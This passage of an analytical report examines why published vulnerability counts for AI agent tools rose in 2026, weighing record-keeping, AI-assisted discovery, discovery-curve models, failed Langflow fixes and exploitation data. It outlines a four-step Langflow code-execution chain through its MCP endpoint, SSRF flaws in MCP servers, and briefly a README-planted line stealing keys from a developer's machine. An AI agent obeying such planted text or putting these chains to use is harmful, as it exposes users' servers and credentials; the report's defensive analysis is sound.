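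Gamblin's revised model, which assumed that the conditions of early 2026 would last, predicted 5,499 CVEs for August, but Google counted 10,740.

### Changes in who numbers flaws

Gamblin attributes the early growth to changes in how CNAs work. The table compares how many CVEs some of the largest CNAs published from January to April of each year.

| CNA | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 785 | 4,313 | +449% |
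| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 | +3,119% |
| VulDB, a vulnerability database | 1,419 | 2,210 | +56% |
| Chrome | 52 | 252 | +385% |
| Mozilla | 73 | 176 | +141% |
| MITRE | 1,823 | 1,293 | −29% |
| Patchstack, for WordPress plug-ins | 3,219 | 1,828 | −43% |

VulnCheck's percentage is so high mainly because it started from 26. GitHub's growth matters far more. GitHub published 2,903 CVEs in all of 2025 and thought it might publish over 50% more in 2026, according to its report *A year of open source vulnerability trends* (2026). It nearly reached that level in four months.

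Gamblin attributes GitHub's rise to a larger team and a campaign to backfill CVE numbers for old advisories, and concludes that the overshoot is "almost entirely explained" by GitHub and VulnCheck. That is too strong even on Gamblin's figures, because the two added 4,339 CVEs, about two thirds of the 6,420 that the forecast missed. Gamblin also doesn't say how many of those 4,339 were old flaws.

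GitHub's figures suggest that many were new. *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (GitHub, 2026) describes private reports, project advisories and CVE requests all rising together. Aviatrix (2026), a security company summarising GitHub's post, gives about 550 private reports a week in January and more than 3,000 by May. The backfill campaign can't have caused that rise, because backfilling an old advisory doesn't require a new private report.

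Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026) suggests which factors in the formula changed. Reports on GitHub rose fourfold in the first three months of 2026 compared with the previous 90 days. The number of people reporting and the number of projects they reported on both more than doubled, and the average number of reports per project roughly doubled. No reporter supplied more than about 3% of the total. Some of these reports will have been wrong.

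Among agent tools, OpenClaw shows how a change in numbering can create a spike. Gamblin lists 5 March as one of the three busiest days of early 2026, partly because VulnCheck published 49 records. Nearly all of these were probably the OpenClaw records that appeared that day, many of them for flaws that had been public for weeks. A monthly chart of CVE records would therefore show a jump in March for flaws mostly made public in February.

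### How much of the rise is due to AI

GitHub's backfill hardly affects the counts from organisations that number their own flaws, so these counts help test the record-keeping explanation. The research group Epoch AI (2026) counts high and critical CVEs from 21 of these organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux project. They had never published more than about 490 in a month before April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit flaws on its own. They published about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July.

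That is strong evidence that people were finding more flaws. Epoch AI leaves out flaws rated low or medium, so its count shouldn't rise just because a company starts numbering trivial bugs it used to fix quietly. The reason people found more is less clear from the figures. Epoch AI thinks AI almost certainly made the search easier, but notes that more people may also have become interested in looking.

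Garrity (2026), in *The First CVE Wave*, is similarly cautious. By mid-May, CVEs were up on the previous year by 563% for Chrome, 170% for Apache projects and 157% for Mozilla. Mozilla had described its use of AI in detail. Garrity suspected that AI had played a part in Chrome's increase but had found no confirmation.

Estimates of the share of vulnerabilities found with AI vary widely. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), VulnCheck combined its own records with a Berkeley project's list and counted 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery by mid-2026. VulnCheck's other figures imply about 35,000 CVEs in the first half of the year, so at most about 3% were attributed to AI. But Josh Bressers, now at VulnCheck, said in November that AI was behind "a majority of what we're seeing", according to KIberblick.

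Both could be roughly right, because the 3% includes only cases where somebody recorded AI's role. CVE records can credit finders, but *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records* (Syed, 2026) found that GitHub's data files omit these credits and that the NVD has none. Even a complete credit may name only a person. Naveen Sunkavally found a serious flaw in Apache's ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between applications, and described the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". If a researcher did similar work without mentioning Claude, the flaw would be counted as an ordinary human find.

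A rough calculation supports Bressers's explanation for the autumn. CVEs averaged about 4,000 a month in 2025 and have averaged about 16,000 a month since September, an increase of about 12,000. GitHub and VulnCheck together added about 1,100 a month in early 2026. Even if all of those were backfill and the two have since tripled that rate, most of the increase would still be unexplained. AI-assisted discovery is the most likely cause of the rest, but this is inferred by elimination, and nobody has measured its share directly.

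### From Glasswing's findings to CVE numbers

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-documented case of AI-assisted discovery, and very few of its findings have become CVE records so far. Since 7 April 2026 it has given selected companies and open-source groups access to Mythos so that they can search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself. Its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026), gave these figures for 2 November:

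| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |
| GitHub advisories issued | 503 |
| CVE numbers issued | 230 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside review, and the other 1,862 came from the confirmed findings. That left more than 4,000 confirmed findings still unreported, although some may be duplicates. Anthropic says human review limits the pace and that it lacks the capacity to report everything it has confirmed.

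Every 100 reports from Anthropic had produced only 4.5 CVE numbers on average. Many maintainers had not yet finished a fix, and some had fixed a flaw without publishing an advisory, a choice Anthropic leaves to them. In May, 97 of 1,596 reported flaws (6%) had a fix, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November, the share had risen to 12%. More CVE numbers will therefore follow even if Anthropic stops searching for flaws.

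VulnCheck's count of published CVEs is higher than Anthropic's because it looks for credits to Anthropic anywhere, including in changes to the Linux kernel. It had found 40 such CVEs in April, soon after the launch. By the middle of the year, Garrity had traced 126 published CVEs to the findings in Anthropic's ledger, and by 9 November VulnCheck attributed 442 to the company. The last two totals may not cover exactly the same set of CVEs, but the increase is probably real. The 442 were only about 0.5% of the CVEs published in 2026.

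VulnCheck considers the programme's results underwhelming. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked VulnCheck's criticism against the dashboard and found that some of it depends on a harsh reading of the figures. For example, VulnCheck reports 217 fixes, the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, whereas the dashboard's 629 includes every fix a maintainer has released. VulnCheck also says that Anthropic has made 7,349 findings public, but that is the number of ledger entries. Until the disclosure period ends, an entry shows little more than a date, a severity rating and a code that reveals nothing about the flaw.

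KIberblick agrees with VulnCheck that the burden on maintainers is real. Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are genuine applies only to the 17% that outside firms reviewed, and the figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

The biggest unknown is how many flaws Glasswing's partners have found in their own products. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October. That is more than all the CVEs published in the year so far, and more than three times the number of suspected flaws on the open-source dashboard. Most of the 129,000 are presumably in partners' software, where a company can fix a flaw without announcing it. If these companies published even a quarter of them, the CVE list would surge again, by over 32,000 records, without developers having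 made any new mistakes.

Even a company that is open about its work, such as Mozilla, can fix many more flaws than it publishes CVEs for. According to Gamblin, one Anthropic model found 22 flaws that Mozilla fixed in version 148 of its Firefox browser, and a newer model found 271 old bugs that Mozilla fixed in version 150. Mozilla published only 176 CVEs from January to April, so many of those 271 bugs can't have had their own CVE numbers by then.

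Glasswing has little direct effect on the count for agent tools. The published CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard are for software such as LibreOffice, Wireshark and the encryption library wolfSSL, and none appears to be for an agent tool. The systematic audit of PraisonAI suggests that the same kind of search works on agent tools, but nobody has counted how many flaws in these tools AI has found.

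### One mistake in many servers

One idea can lead a researcher to flaws in many packages, but the product formula treats each package's flaws as separate discoveries. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found the same type of flaw in MCP servers from Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital agency and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. All five fixed it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*.

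The flaw is server-side request forgery. The server does not check where an agent-supplied address leads before fetching it, so whoever controls the agent can reach internal systems. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases had this flaw, numbered CVE-2026-14540 with a severity score of 8.0. The toolbox did not restrict redirects or check the IP address it was connecting to. Google's fix added lists of allowed and blocked addresses.

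Mohiuddin had argued in May that the cause was structural, and predicted that teams with no shared code would make the same mistake. The five cases fit that prediction, but they are not a strict test of it, because Mohiuddin was looking for this flaw and the article gives no count of the servers that turned out to be safe. Fetching an address that a model supplies is a very common job for an MCP server, so many developers would plausibly get it wrong. The security company Bishop Fox describes further cases in Microsoft's MarkItDown, the mcp-atlassian server and OpenClaw.

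A flaw in adapted code may not come from the original. JPMorgan adapted its server from an Amazon project, but the mistake seems to have been introduced afterward. Amazon's version never fetched an address supplied by the caller. JPMorgan's had two tools for fetching pages, one that checked the address against a list of permitted sites and another that fetched any address. This affects the count because copies of one faulty server could share a CVE number, while five separate mistakes can produce five records.

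A known pattern also makes similar flaws easier to find. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 servers for this flaw and 3% fail. The month's count could rise by 30, although the developers may have made those mistakes at any time over the previous two years. If all 30 servers had used the same faulty library, the same test would have added only one to the count.

Duplicate numbers also raise the counts slightly. On Anthropic's dashboard, at least four findings have two CVE numbers each, including one in FreeBSD and one in wolfSSL. In some of these cases a CNA may have decided that one report described two flaws, but a simple count of records doesn't distinguish those cases from accidental duplicates.

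### Discovery curves

Researchers can't keep finding flaws in one unchanging program at a growing rate, because the flaws run out. In the mid-2000s, the computer scientists Omar Alhazmi and Yashwant Malaiya modeled the total number found as an S-curve. Discoveries are slow at first because few people look at a new program. They speed up as the program becomes popular, then slow down as the remaining flaws get scarcer.

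In the model, Ω is the number of flaws found so far and *B* is the number that will ever be found. The rate of discovery is

dΩ/dt = *A* × Ω × (*B* − Ω)

The Ω on the right stands for growing attention, and (*B* − Ω) is the number of flaws left. The constant *A* sets the speed. Solving the equation gives

Ω(*t*) = *B* / (1 + *BC* × e^(−*ABt*))

where the constant *C* depends on how many flaws were known at the start.

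Suppose a program has 100 flaws to find and two are known at launch, so *BC* is 49. Let *AB* be 0.3 per month. The formula gives 11 known flaws after six months, 43 after a year, 82 after 18 months and 96 after two years. Discovery is fastest at about 13 months, when half the flaws are known.

The second column of this table shows how many new flaws people find in that program each half-year. The other columns show what happens if developers keep launching similar programs.

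| Half-year | One program | One new program every half-year | Number of launches doubles every half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 32 | 41 | 50 |
| 3 | 39 | 80 | 139 |
| 4 | 15 | 94 | 292 |
| 5 | 3 | 97 | 587 |

By the fifth half-year, people find almost nothing new in the first program. With one launch every half-year, the combined count rises for about two years and then stays at about 98. If launches keep doubling, the count keeps roughly doubling too, even though every program follows the same curve. Agent tooling currently looks more like the last column. The total can therefore rise even as older tools run out of easily found flaws.

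The model is much less useful for predicting where a particular tool's curve will flatten. If the program had 1,000 flaws instead of 100, with the same starting point and the same value of *AB*, the formula would give 12 known flaws after six months instead of 11. Nobody could tell the two programs apart at that stage. OpenClaw published 602 advisories in the fifteen weeks after it began issuing them, and these could cover most of its flaws or a small part of them.

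The assumption of a fixed total is also doubtful. Agent tools often change every week, and new features bring new flaws. Better search methods can also raise *B* by exposing flaws that nobody could realistically have found before. Firefox had been through decades of review when the newer Anthropic model found those 271 bugs. curl is also heavily tested, and Garrity notes Stenberg's observation that running different AI models over time keeps turning up different bugs. A curve can also flatten while flaws remain, because researchers have moved on to a more fashionable subject.

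### What can be measured for agent tools

Of the five factors, only some have any direct measurement for agent tools, and none has a reliable trend.

| Factor | Evidence for agent tools | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| Packages in use | Registry sizes, public repositories, downloads of the MCP development kits | Clear growth, but no count of packages that people actually use |
| Share examined | A few scans with known samples | A guess for any given month |
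| Flaws found per examined package | ToFu's 253 bugs in 273 servers, among other scans | Several measurements, with methods too different to show a trend |
| Share published | Individual cases such as Comment and Control | A guess, because silent fixes are invisible |
| Share numbered | 80% of the reviewed advisories for AI tools on PyPI in early 2026 | One good measurement, with no earlier figure to compare |

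We can infer almost nothing about the quality of MCP servers from the rise in published MCP flaws between 2024 and 2025, because hardly any servers existed before 2025 for researchers to find flaws in.

Costa's figures for PyPI show that monthly advisories for AI tools roughly tripled between January and June 2026, even without PraisonAI. The figures include GitHub advisories with and without CVE numbers, so the numbering of older advisories can't have caused the increase. Growth in the number of packages could explain some of it, but that number would have to grow very quickly to explain a threefold rise in six months. A more likely explanation is that people are looking for flaws more, or finding more when they look, especially as private reports to GitHub for all software rose more than fivefold between January and May.

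Even so, newer agent tools may contain more mistakes, perhaps because inexperienced developers are writing them quickly with AI. That would raise *f*, but so would running a better scanner on the same code. The monthly count alone isn't enough to tell which is happening.

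## What would show that the ecosystem is maturing

In a maturing ecosystem, developers make fewer serious mistakes, fix them properly, and get the fixes to users before attackers exploit the flaws. The number of published flaws can rise even as this happens. The OpenSSL project, which maintains a widely used encryption library, published many more flaws in the years after the 2014 Heartbleed bug than before it, partly because its developers finally had the money and people to review the code.

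### Three readings of the rise

One interpretation is that the software is at fault. In *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity write that many AI products are new and "overlook security first principles". All three work for VulnCheck, which runs decoy servers and sees what attackers do to them.

Dumbris takes a calmer view, arguing that MCP is in a discovery phase "that every protocol goes through" once it has enough users to interest researchers. Dumbris cites HTTP, the login standard OAuth and the query language GraphQL as examples. Dumbris wrongly believed that MCP had no CVEs before 2026, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

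Costa thinks a high count mostly shows that somebody has looked, and compares the audit of PraisonAI to a home inspection in which "somebody finally opened every cabinet". Jerry Gamblin attributes the early 2026 surge across all software to changes in how CNAs work, which would make record-keeping another reason for high counts.

None of these people holds only one view. Costa also thinks that flaws in AI tools really are more severe than others, and Dumbris calls the mistakes basic. The readings still lead to different predictions:

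| What to measure | If the software is unusually unsafe | If this is a normal discovery phase | If attention and record-keeping drive the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same test, repeated on new releases | Keeps finding many serious flaws | Finds fewer over time | Finds about as many, while the published count rises |
| Flaws reported in one old release | Keep coming for years | Rise, then fall | Follow the number of people looking |
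| Repairs | Often fail | Fail less often over time | No clear prediction |
| Flaws that attackers use | Rise as more people install the software | Rise, then fall | Need not follow the published count |

The top two rows would best distinguish between the readings, but nobody seems to have measured either for agent tools. Researchers measured the second for operating systems about twenty years ago and disagreed about the result.

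### Do flaws run out?

If a program contains a limited number of flaws, finding and fixing them should leave fewer for attackers. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* looked for that effect in a 2003 copy of ICAT, the forerunner of the NVD, but found no reliable evidence of it.

Rescorla counted the flaws that people found each quarter in four operating system releases. The totals were 111 in Windows NT 4.0, 106 in Solaris 2.5.1, 51 in Red Hat Linux 7.0 and 39 in FreeBSD 4.0. The rate of discovery showed no statistically clear decline in any of them. Rescorla then grouped 1,391 flaws from a larger set of programs by the year in which he estimated developers had introduced them. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in the rate of discovery.

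Pooling all the flaws did produce a decline, though Rescorla warned that the pooled data exaggerate it. The study period was short, so nobody could yet have found a ten-year-old flaw in a three-year-old program. The fitted curve was

discovery rate = *N* × *b* × e^(−*bt*)

where *N* is the number of flaws at the start, *b* sets the speed of the decline and *t* is time. The data gave 1/*b* as 48.6 months. The time to find half the flaws is ln 2 / *b*, or about 34 months, and a year of searching finds only 22% of them. Rescorla rounds the half-life to two and a half years in one place and three and a half in another. This was the most favourable estimate, and the data could not rule out no decline at all.

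Rescorla drew an uncomfortable conclusion about disclosure. Publishing a flaw tells attackers about it, so it reduces harm only if

*p* × (private harm + public harm) > public harm

Here *p* is the chance that an attacker would otherwise find the flaw independently. Private harm comes from attacks before anyone else knows about the flaw, and public harm from attacks after publication. If public harm is 100 and private harm is 20, *p* has to exceed 83% for publishing to do more good than harm. If a program has an almost endless supply of flaws, an attacker is very unlikely to find any particular one, so publishing it does more harm than good.

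That argument is weaker now because it assumes that researchers find flaws in random order, but people with similar AI tools may well find the same ones, as Daniel Stenberg suspected in curl's case.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter answered Rescorla with better data on one system, OpenBSD. They chose it because its developers were known for taking security seriously and every change to its code was public. For each flaw, they read the old source code to find when the mistake first appeared, instead of relying on the versions listed in a database.

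Researchers followed OpenBSD for seven and a half years, from version 2.3 in May 1998 to November 2005. Developers fixed 140 flaws in that time. The researchers called 87 of these foundational because they were in code from before the study began. People reported 58 foundational flaws in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. Using a fitted model, the researchers estimated that people were reporting one foundational flaw every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end, and that they had found about two thirds of all the foundational flaws.

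The decline was slow. Half of the reported foundational flaws took at least 2.6 years to find, and 61% of OpenBSD's code at the end of the study period was still unchanged since version 2.3.

Neither study could measure how hard people were looking, so OpenBSD's decline could partly reflect researchers moving on to other systems. This is plausible because *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that in Mozilla's software and the web server Tomcat, the number of people committing security fixes moved in proportion to the number of fixes. The additional people may have led to more fixes, or they may have joined because there was more to fix.

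### What carries over to young packages

OpenBSD shows why a total can hide improvement. Adding up the researchers' figures by release gives this:

| Flaws fixed | First seven releases, 1998–2001 | Last eight releases, 2001–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| In foundational code | 55 | 32 |
| In newer code | 18 | 35 |
| Total | 73 | 67 |

People looking for flaws found far fewer in the old code, but the growing amount of newer code nearly made up the difference, so the total barely fell. Developers add code to agent tools much faster, so the total there could easily rise even while the older code improves.

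The method applies to agent tools better than the numbers do. A researcher could choose a release of Langflow or OpenClaw from early 2025, date each later flaw from the source history, and count how many were already in that release. CVE records alone aren't reliable enough for this, because they may make some flaws look older than they are. IBM, which owns Langflow, gives 1.0.0 as the first affected version in most of its recent bulletins, while the developer of a public tool for testing one of those flaws gives 1.5.0. Rescorla had the opposite problem, because ICAT often left out old versions and made flaws look younger than they were.

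MCP has existed for only two years, less than the 2.6 years it took people to report half of OpenBSD's foundational flaws. AI tools should speed up the search, but a clear decline in reported flaws by the end of 2026 would still be surprisingly early. Developers will also replace some code before its flaw reports can decline.

A decline would not prove that the flaws were gone, either. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both projects became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. The Firefox data stop in 2020, and six years later an Anthropic model found 271 old bugs in the browser. The earlier decline showed that flaws had become harder to find with the methods available then.

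### Fixed versions and time to fix

Maintainers of the best-studied AI packages fix most of the flaws that people report. Of the 261 advisories Costa checked for these packages, 250 listed a fixed version. For comparison, all 53 advisories Costa checked for three established Python web projects (Django, aiohttp and Wagtail) listed one.

The small gap between 96% and 100% is evidence against the idea that AI projects neglect security reports, but the measure is too easy to satisfy to show much more. A listed fix may not work. Also, under coordinated disclosure, people usually publish a flaw after a fix is ready, so flaws that maintainers ignore may never enter the sample.

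The exceptions also matter, even though they are few. Costa names two of the five advisories that have no fixed version, fix commit or notice from the maker, including CVE-2026-0770 in Langflow. According to Reiter and colleagues, VulnCheck recorded attacks on that flaw in February 2026, and CISA added it to its catalogue in July.

Time to fix would be a better sign, but measuring it requires the date of the private report, which most advisories leave out. No median appears to have been published for agent tools. In one bad case, Trend Micro's researchers reported another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-0768, in July 2025, according to Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks*. It became public in January 2026. Attacks began on 29 August, and decoy systems had logged 360 attempts by 1 September. More than 13 months after the private report, Holm Security's *Cybercriminals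 are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* (2026) advised users to upgrade but to treat the upgrade as unverified, because the vendor had not confirmed that it closed the flaw.

### Old mistakes and severe ones

Almost everyone who studies these flaws notices that they are of old types. Dumbris compares MCP developers who join untrusted text into commands to people building web forms in 2005. This pattern could mean that the software is unsafe, since developers have known how to avoid these mistakes for decades. It is equally consistent with a discovery phase, because people find the easiest flaws first.

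A more informative sign would be whether the same types of flaw keep appearing in new code. Langflow provides a small piece of evidence. In August 2026, IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization* disclosed that some outdated addresses for building workflows still worked but did not check who owned the workflow, although the current version of the feature did. The developers had evidently learned to add the check but had not fixed or removed the old code.

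The severity mix has a similar problem. Costa's figures give two examples of mature, heavily examined packages. Over six months, aiohttp had 29 advisories, 3% of them high or critical, and pypdf, a library for reading PDF files, had 26, none of them high or critical. In PraisonAI's main package, 87% were high or critical. Costa cautions against judging packages by the number of advisories they have.

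A move towards the aiohttp pattern would be encouraging, but part of the gap may be permanent. A flaw in a program that runs shell commands can give an attacker control of the machine, while a flaw in a PDF reader often just crashes it. Following one product over time is therefore fairer than comparing an agent framework with a PDF library. Even then, the mix of severities may change slowly. When Rescorla repeated the analysis with only the high-severity flaws, they ran out slightly more slowly than the rest.

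### Langflow and the fixes that did not hold

Langflow is the best-documented case of failed fixes in an agent tool. Much of the trouble came from its automatic login, which was on by default and let anyone who could reach the server log in as the superuser, the account with full control.

On 2 July 2026, IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* described how an attacker could get a superuser token (a temporary digital pass) from the login address, then send Python code to a second address that was meant only to check code but also ran parts of it. IBM told users to upgrade to version 1.10.1. Within 33 days, both VulnCheck and CISA had listed the flaw as exploited.

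The fix was incomplete. On 28 October IBM disclosed four more flaws, two of them scored 9.8, in every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) quotes IBM's description of one as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". The shorter-lived tokens from earlier repairs hardly hindered an attacker who could simply ask for another. Trent explains how the two critical flaws work together:

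1. The attacker requests a login and receives a superuser session.
2. With that session, the attacker connects to Langflow's MCP address and lists the tools it offers.
3. Some of those tools create and edit workflows, so the attacker creates one that contains Python code.
4. The attacker runs the workflow, and the server executes the code.

The July attack had the same first step. IBM had closed one way to run code with a stolen session but had left sessions easy to steal.

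Two other parts of Langflow had similar trouble that year:

| Part of Langflow | Earlier problem | Later problem |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic login | July: anyone could get a long-lasting superuser token | October: anyone could still get a session |
| Building public workflows | March: outsiders could run code | July: a list of forbidden components missed several that run code |
| Login for MCP projects | An earlier repair, which IBM doesn't identify | August: the server treated callers without a key as the superuser in some configurations |

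The March flaw, CVE-2026-33017, was serious enough that attackers used it within hours, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical Langflow RCE Vulnerability CVE-2026-33017 Exploited Within Hours*. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-13448* (2026) describes the July problem at the same address. A list of forbidden components is a fragile defence when a product keeps adding components, because a developer has to remember to update the list each time.

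Repeated failures at the same few points support the view that the software is unsafe, at least for Langflow in 2026. But incomplete fixes happen in all software, and they are found only when somebody tests them. Langflow gets an unusual amount of attention, so researchers may have caught failures there that go unnoticed elsewhere. A fair comparison would need the share of fixes that fail within, say, a year for each of several products that researchers examine equally closely.

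The most encouraging change also came in the October release, version 1.13.0, which turns automatic login off by default. This protects people who never read the security advice. Version 1.12.8 had left the setting on, even though its code included a warning that it was only for development. However, users who relied on automatic login have to prepare their accounts before upgrading, and the 1.12 series has no fixed version for those who want to wait.

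IBM's openness is another good sign. It publishes its own bulletins, assigns CVE numbers and scores, and admits when an earlier fix failed. In a bulletin from 31 July, IBM (2026) credited two outside researchers by name. By contrast, Anthropic, Google and GitHub paid for the Comment and Control reports without publishing any advisory.

The bulletins still leave gaps. IBM listed no workaround for the July attack, although Intruder's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026) recommends switching off automatic login if an upgrade isn't possible. The October bulletin doesn't make clear whether servers with the setting off were vulnerable.

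This openness also raises the count. The two mistakes combined in the July attack each have a CVE number, and the combination has a third. On 29 October, the day after the four new flaws were published, IBM published records for 29 others, so Langflow's total rose by 33 in two days. Readers can infer very little from that increase about what its developers did that week.

### Flowise and the users who did not update

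A correct fix protects only the people who install it. Flowise had a flaw, CVE-2025-59528, in the component that connects to MCP servers. Intruder's *CVE-2025-59528* rates its severity at 10.0, the maximum. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker needed only an API token, a key that programs use to log in, and that Flowise fixed the flaw in version 3.0.6 in September 2025.

VulnCheck saw the first attacks in April 2026, about seven months later. According to Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution*, all the early activity came from a single Starlink internet address. VulnCheck's Caitlin Condon counted 12,000 to 15,000 Flowise installations on the public internet. That count includes any installations that had already been updated, though some people treated it as the number of vulnerable machines.

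Attackers often reach patched flaws on machines whose owners haven't updated, as they did with Flowise. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* is therefore wrong to describe a flaw that a vendor finds and patches as one "an attacker never reaches". The attacks are weak evidence about whether Flowise's developers improved after September 2025 and stronger evidence about the people who run it. A useful measure of those people's progress would be the share of installations on a safe version 30 or 90 days after a fix. VulnCheck can still find hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers online, but it has not published that share for either product.

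### How often attackers use published flaws

VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026 give the clearest picture of attacks. Garrity counted 495 flaws with new evidence of exploitation, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in that period. That percentage had peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery.

The two percentages measure different things. The 1.3% is a true share, because the 14 exploited flaws are among the 1,061. The 1.4% compares two separate groups, and many of the 495 flaws were old, including 148 that had been public for more than a year. It therefore doesn't show that attackers will use only 1.4% of the CVEs published in early 2026. The 1.3% will probably rise as the 1,061 flaws age, since many of them had been public for only a few weeks or months.

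A falling ratio doesn't mean fewer attacks. Garrity reports that the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months, while the number of published CVEs rose by 45%. Working backwards from those figures gives approximately:

| | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVEs published | 24,400 | 35,400 | +45% |
| Flaws newly known to be exploited | 450 | 495 | +10% |
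| Ratio | 1.8% | 1.4% | −24% |

Attackers used more flaws than before, but the number of published flaws grew faster. This is plausible because an attacker needs only one working way into a server and gains little from having more. Many of the additional flaws are also in software that few people use, or are too minor to be worth exploiting.

The number of exploited flaws also doesn't measure how many attacks occur. Attackers made more than 15,000 successful attempts on Reiter and colleagues' decoy servers using just three Langflow flaws. Only two of those flaws are among Garrity's 495, because VulnCheck had already listed the third in 2025. If attackers hit ten times as many servers with the same three flaws, neither the count nor the ratio would change.

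Attackers also seem to be getting faster. The median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. However, the share of exploited flaws that were already under attack by publication day fell from 29% to 23%. About 200 CVEs had known attacks within 31 days, about the same as in Garrity's comparison periods.

The median time between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation can fall even if attackers get no faster. Suppose attackers start using five flaws 10, 60, 120, 400 and 900 days after publication, so that the median is 120 days. If they lost interest in older flaws and never used the last two, the median would drop to 60 days, although they used the other three no sooner. More decoy servers would also shorten the measured time by catching the first attack earlier. For a company deciding how quickly to patch,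 the range matters more than the median. Attackers took hours to use one Langflow flaw and about seven months to use another.

### The agent tools that attackers use

AI products accounted for 28 of the 495 exploited flaws, or just under 6%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports 163 in content management systems, such as WordPress, and 68 in network equipment. Garrity's list of AI products includes Langflow, Flowise, n8n, LiteLLM, OpenClaw, PraisonAI, Dify and MCPJam Inspector. It also includes software that only runs or manages models, such as Ollama and MLflow.

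Reiter and colleagues knew of one exploited Langflow flaw before 2026 and twelve by mid-August. CVE-2026-0768 brought the total to thirteen by the end of the month. Expel was tracking 121 Langflow CVEs at about that time, so attackers had used roughly one in ten. That is far above the overall ratio, but Langflow is an extreme case and the two ratios are calculated differently.

Langflow appeals to attackers because people often put it on the public internet and it stores keys for AI services, databases and cloud accounts. One attacker on a VulnCheck decoy installed a program to collect such keys. Another used the server to mine cryptocurrency and then scanned for more victims. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, advises anyone whose server was exposed to treat all the keys on it as stolen. When that advice appeared in early November, nobody had reported attacks using the October flaws.

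Part of the increase comes from better observation. VulnCheck set up its Langflow decoys in 2026 because it expected attacks. It saw activity on its decoys for 10 of the 28 exploited AI flaws (36%), compared with 51 of the 467 other exploited flaws (11%). A company that runs more decoys of one type of software will detect more attacks on it. Numbering has an effect too. Garrity links the growth in exploited CVEs since 2024 to WordPress security companies assigning many more identifiers for plug-ins.

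Another limitation of the list is that nearly everything on it can run as a server that strangers can reach, and none of the named products is an ordinary MCP server of the kind that runs on a developer's laptop. Attackers may be leaving local servers alone, or their attacks may be going undetected. An internet decoy would never detect an attack that uses a line planted in a README to steal a key from someone's own machine, and the victim might not notice it either.

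### Which reading fits best

Attention and record-keeping explain the recent speed of the rise better than the other two readings. Monthly advisories for AI tools on PyPI tripled between January and June 2026, and developers are unlikely to have become three times as careless in those months. The number of people reporting flaws was growing quickly during that period, and a batch such as IBM's 29 records can shift a monthly count on its own.

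That reading does not show that the software is safe. More attention can't explain why so many of the flaws people find involve missing authentication, or why Langflow kept granting superuser sessions after IBM had announced a fix. It seems fair to say that Langflow's makers neglected basic precautions, at least until the default changed in October. But the evidence doesn't support saying the same of agent tools in general. Langflow gets attention because it has serious flaws, so it may not be typical, and nobody has tested agent tools and ordinary young software with the same method and effort.

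The discovery-phase reading is the hardest to judge because only the first half of what it predicts can have happened so far. Like the other readings, it correctly predicts a surge. It differs in also predicting a later decline in flaws found in old code, which took six years to become statistically clear in OpenBSD.

Two fairly cheap measurements would show more about whether the ecosystem is maturing than another year of CVE totals. The first is to run one scanner, with unchanged settings, on the same random sample of packages every six months. Researchers could start with the 273 MCP servers that Ananto and colleagues tested with ToFu, as long as they also tested a fresh sample of new servers each time. If the new servers had fewer bugs than the 2026 group, that would suggest developers were learning. The second is to retest old fixes. A researcher could try to get around a hundred repairs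 in several agent tools and compare the results with those for a hundred repairs in ordinary web software of a similar age.
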